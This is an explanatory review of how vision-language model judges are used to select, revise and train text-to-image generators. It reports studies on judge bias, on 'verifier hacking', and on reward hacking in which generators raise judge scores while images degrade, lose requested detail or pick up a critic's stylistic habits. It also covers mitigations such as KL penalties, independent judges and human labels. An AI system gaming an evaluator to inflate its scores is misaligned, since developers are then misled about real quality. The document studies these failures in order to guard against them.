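*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two systems based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts. In the first, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B chose the best of 16 images using VQAScore's question. The second made a single image with a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning to make images that score highly with GenEval's object detector. People labelled one image from each system for every prompt, without knowing which system had made it. The table shows the share of images that each kind of judge accepted.

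| Judge | Best of 16 | One image from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, small questions | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |

People put the trained generator 5.5 points ahead, but Qwen3-VL scored the two systems almost equally. It passed 95% of the correct images from each system, but it also passed 34.7% of InternVL's wrong choices, compared with 18.8% of the trained generator's wrong images. InternVL had picked each image from 16 candidates, so its wrong choices tended to have faults that VLMs miss. The detector erred in favour of the trained generator, passing 90% of its correct images but only 79% of InternVL's correct choices. Each automatic judge was therefore biased towards the system that a similar judge had helped to produce.

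Selection still raised the share of images that passed both automatic judges, from 41.2% for a single image from the untrained generator to 58.8% for the best of 16. A perfect judge would have reached 75.6% with the same candidates. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 raised InternVL's result only to 60.3%. Sixteen images also take about 16 times as much compute time as one. Nearly all of that time is spent on generation, since each image takes 1.75 seconds to make and 0.04 seconds to judge.

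*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), in which a judge chooses from up to 195 images, calls this problem verifier hacking. It warns that a judge that scores beauty may pick an attractive image missing details from the prompt.

### Revising an output from the judge's criticism

In a revision loop, the judge also explains what is wrong with the image. If the prompt specifies four monkeys and the image shows three, the judge reports the wrong count and writes a more explicit prompt. The generator makes a new image from that prompt, and this repeats until the judge accepts an image or the program reaches its limit.

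Each retry gives a wrong image another chance of a false pass, so the 65% calculation also applies to ten failed attempts. False fails also send correct images back for changes that may ruin them. A developer can limit this damage by saving every version.

In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, one round of revision raised Qwen-Image-2512's score on GenEval 2 from 31.8 to 38.9, and a second round raised it to 41.5. The VLM that wrote the criticism and the official judge both came from the Qwen3-VL family. With InternVL3.5-38B as the judge, the score rose from 48.8 to 55.3 and then to 56.6, so the gain didn't depend on a Qwen judge.

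Revision can also add details nobody asked for. The critic typically expanded a 10-word prompt to more than 20 words and often added scenery or lighting. When the researchers told the critic to describe every scene in warm sunset light, one round of revision increased the share of sunset-lit images from 1.4% to 64.9%.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

*DreamSync* (2023) is an early method for training a generator on VLM feedback. It has five steps:

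1. The language model PaLM 2 writes prompts and questions about them. The study starts with 28,250 prompts.
2. The generator makes eight images for each prompt.
3. The VLM BLIP-2 answers the questions, and another model, VILA, scores each image's appearance.
4. A program discards images that score too low on either measure and keeps the best-looking one that remains, if any.
5. The generator trains on the images kept, and the process starts again.

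After three rounds, the generator SDXL's average TIFA score rose from 83.5% to 85.2%. BLIP-2 provided both the training feedback and this score, so the researchers repeated the test with a different VLM, PaLI, and the score rose from 90.1% to 92.0%. On a separate set of 1,060 prompts, the share of details that human raters judged correct rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. The gains were at least as large with PaLI and with people, so they probably didn't come from BLIP-2's errors.

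Reinforcement learning depends more heavily on exact scores. In GRPO, for example, training makes an image more or less likely according to its advantage within a group made for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, the last has an advantage of 1.73. If they score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last also has an advantage of 1.73, even though a difference of 0.01 may be noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that amplifying such small differences encourages generators to exploit irrelevant features, a problem researchers call over-optimization, or reward hacking. In one run, the score from the preference model HPSv2 kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160.

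Training can also cause benchmark drift because it moves the generator's outputs away from the images that a fixed reward model learned from, as *HPSv3++* (2026) points out.

### Scores that rise without better images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small generator Janus-Pro-1B separately on several rewards. One, called ORM, was a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The ORM score rose steadily during training, but scores for human preference and appearance fell, and VQAScore showed no consistent improvement.

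The researchers then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images in which one image had a structural fault, such as a duplicated limb or a distorted tennis racket. ORM scored the faultless image higher in 39 pairs and the faulty one higher in 14, and gave both the same score in 149. Training on ORM therefore did little to discourage these faults. It still improved the generator's scores on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.242 to 0.321 for consistency with the prompt and from 0.355 to 0.475 for realism. Adding a second reward that penalised visible artefacts raised realism further, to 0.560.

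Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the open generator FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of outputs. One version learned only from a checklist, for which Qwen3.6-27B answered an average of 18 questions per image. A full training run generated about 170,000 images. When Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each compared this version with the original generator, it won only about 37% of comparisons with each judge, where 50% would mean no change.

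These comparisons covered overall quality as well as prompt match, so they don't show that the new version met fewer requirements. But its images lost detail, and some lost a style or scenery the prompt had requested. Hong and colleagues likewise found that training on ORM or an object detector produced simpler scenes centred on the required objects. Adding a background that isn't on the checklist doesn't raise the score, and a plain background may make objects easier for a judge to recognise.

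Training on a preference model alone kept raising that model's score, but the generator increasingly left out requested content. When Ban and colleagues combined the preference model with the checklist, the generator won 59% of the comparisons that Gemini judged, but it sometimes made required objects too obvious. When one prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

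Their final version added checks for unwanted content and known faults. Its Arena rating, based on blind human votes, was 69 points above the original generator's, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons. Its win rate had been 66% with Gemini as the judge and 57% with GPT-5.4, so people confirmed the improvement. These votes measured preference rather than whether each image met its requirements.

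Bhatnagar's human labels provide more direct evidence that training can help generators meet requirements. On 79 prompts that specified the relative positions of objects, people accepted a single image from the trained generator 92% of the time. The untrained generator had eight attempts at each prompt, but a person found a correct image for only 52% of prompts. But the reward came from an object detector, so the result doesn't show that a VLM reward would work as well.

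### Whether a generator learns the critic's habits

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tested whether training on a VLM's criticism also passes on its stylistic habits. The paper's method, Hindsight Twins, is meant to separate the correction from everything else in the critic's rewritten prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. The critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, writes a scene description with a gap for the number, perhaps placing the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A program fills the gap with "four" in one copy and "three" in the other. The generators in this study start from noise and repeatedly predict how to change it into an image. The method compares these predictions, written v, for the two descriptions:

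target = v(user's prompt) + k × [v(description with "four") − v(description with "three")]

The log and sunset appear in both descriptions, so their effects largely cancel out. The number k sets the strength of the correction. The method skips the correction for images that the critic accepts.

Over four to six rounds of training, this raised scores on unseen GenEval 2 prompts from 33.9 to 45.3 for Qwen-Image-2512 and from 19.6 to 30.7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FLUX.2-klein's score rose only from 23.5 to 25.4. Scores from the second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, also rose for all three, by 8.8, 12.5 and 3.0 points. The study has no human ratings to confirm these gains.

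To test for habits, the researchers told the critic to describe every revised scene as a vintage photograph, or as lit by either sunset or cold light. These instructions changed at most about 1% of its pass/fail decisions. The table compares Hindsight Twins with two alternatives when the critic favoured vintage photographs. One alternative trains on the critic's full rewrite, and the other contrasts that rewrite with a version of the user's prompt edited to describe the faulty image.

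| Training method | FLUX.2-klein score | Vintage images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 score | Vintage images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 3.8% | 19.6 | 2.6% |
| Full rewrite | 25.6 | 93.4% | 22.0 | 84.4% |
| Rewrite against edited prompt | 28.5 | 94.2% | 11.4 | 99.9% |
| Hindsight Twins | 24.4 | 2.7% | 31.2 | 2.9% |

For FLUX.2-klein, the method that the GenEval 2 judge scored highest also made nearly every image look vintage. The judge didn't penalise this because none of its questions covered unrequested styles. A developer who chose a generator by score alone would have picked the one that added the vintage look.

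Hindsight Twins kept the injected styles near their original rates, but it may have introduced a bias toward plain backgrounds. With an ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion's images that had them rose from 62% to 76%.

Random mistakes in the critiques did much less damage than consistent habits, which push training the same way every time. When the researchers replaced half of the critiques with ones written for other prompts, the score after training fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, and no new style appeared.

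### Why a second judge may not help

A developer can use one judge for selection or training and another for the final test. The second judge helps only if it detects errors that the first one misses. In the example with ten wrong candidates, the first judge selects a wrong image 65% of the time. The table shows how often that image also passes the final test.

| Second judge's false-pass rate on images chosen by the first | Wrong image passes both |
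|---|---|
| 10%, as on ordinary wrong images | 6.5% |
| 35% | 23% |
| 100%, because the judges share every error | 65% |

The middle row is close to Bhatnagar's measurement, in which Qwen3-VL passed 34.7% of InternVL's wrong choices. InternVL3.5-8B contains a language model from the Qwen family, so the two judges were not fully independent. But two other VLM judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made similar errors.

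Judges that answer the same questions all miss whatever those questions leave out. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the second judge's answers to the GenEval 2 questions couldn't reveal the vintage look either, so the researchers asked it a separate question about style. Bhatnagar recommends using a final judge that works differently from both the training reward and the selection judge, or having a person check the selected images.

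A judge used for the final evaluation is less independent if developers also use it to choose which version of a generator to keep. Ban and colleagues compared five saved versions from each training run and reported the one that Gemini preferred. Gemini's 66% is therefore probably a little too high, and GPT-5.4's 57% is better evidence.

### Hidden prompts, limits on training and human labels

Testing a generator on hidden prompts, which it hasn't trained on, shows whether its improvement extends beyond the training prompts. Hindsight Twins raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 49.0 even when all 800 training prompts were separate from that benchmark. Ban and colleagues' final generator still won 60% of comparisons on 791 prompts from another benchmark. But hidden prompts don't correct the judge's errors, since a judge that overlooks extra limbs will overlook them on new prompts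 too.

Developers can also limit how far training moves a generator from its original version. A common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = average score − β × distance from the original generator

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its original behaviour. In *GARDO* (2025), this penalty reduced reward hacking but slowed learning, so accuracy on GenEval reached only 0.72 after 400 steps. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training, which kept scores high and produced fewer blank white backgrounds.

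Stopping training early is simpler, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this avoids the collapse without removing its cause. A safeguard may also look effective only because it slowed training, so *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares generators at equal reward.

If passing a check for known faults earns points, a generator can start optimizing for the check itself. When Ban and colleagues rewarded images for avoiding garbled text and unwanted photorealism, the generator won 53% of comparisons judged by Gemini. When avoiding a fault earned nothing but having one cancelled any positive preference score, the generator won 63%.

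Human labels on the selected or newly trained outputs are the best protection, because the judge's accuracy on random images may not apply to them. The sample has to be large enough to show which method is better. In Bhatnagar's first human comparison, which covered only 80 prompts, the trained generator led best-of-16 selection by an estimated 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points behind to 8.8 points ahead. In the later check on all 398 prompts, it led by an estimated 5.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.3. If the developer uses these labels to adjust the judge or choose a version of the generator, the next test needs new labels.
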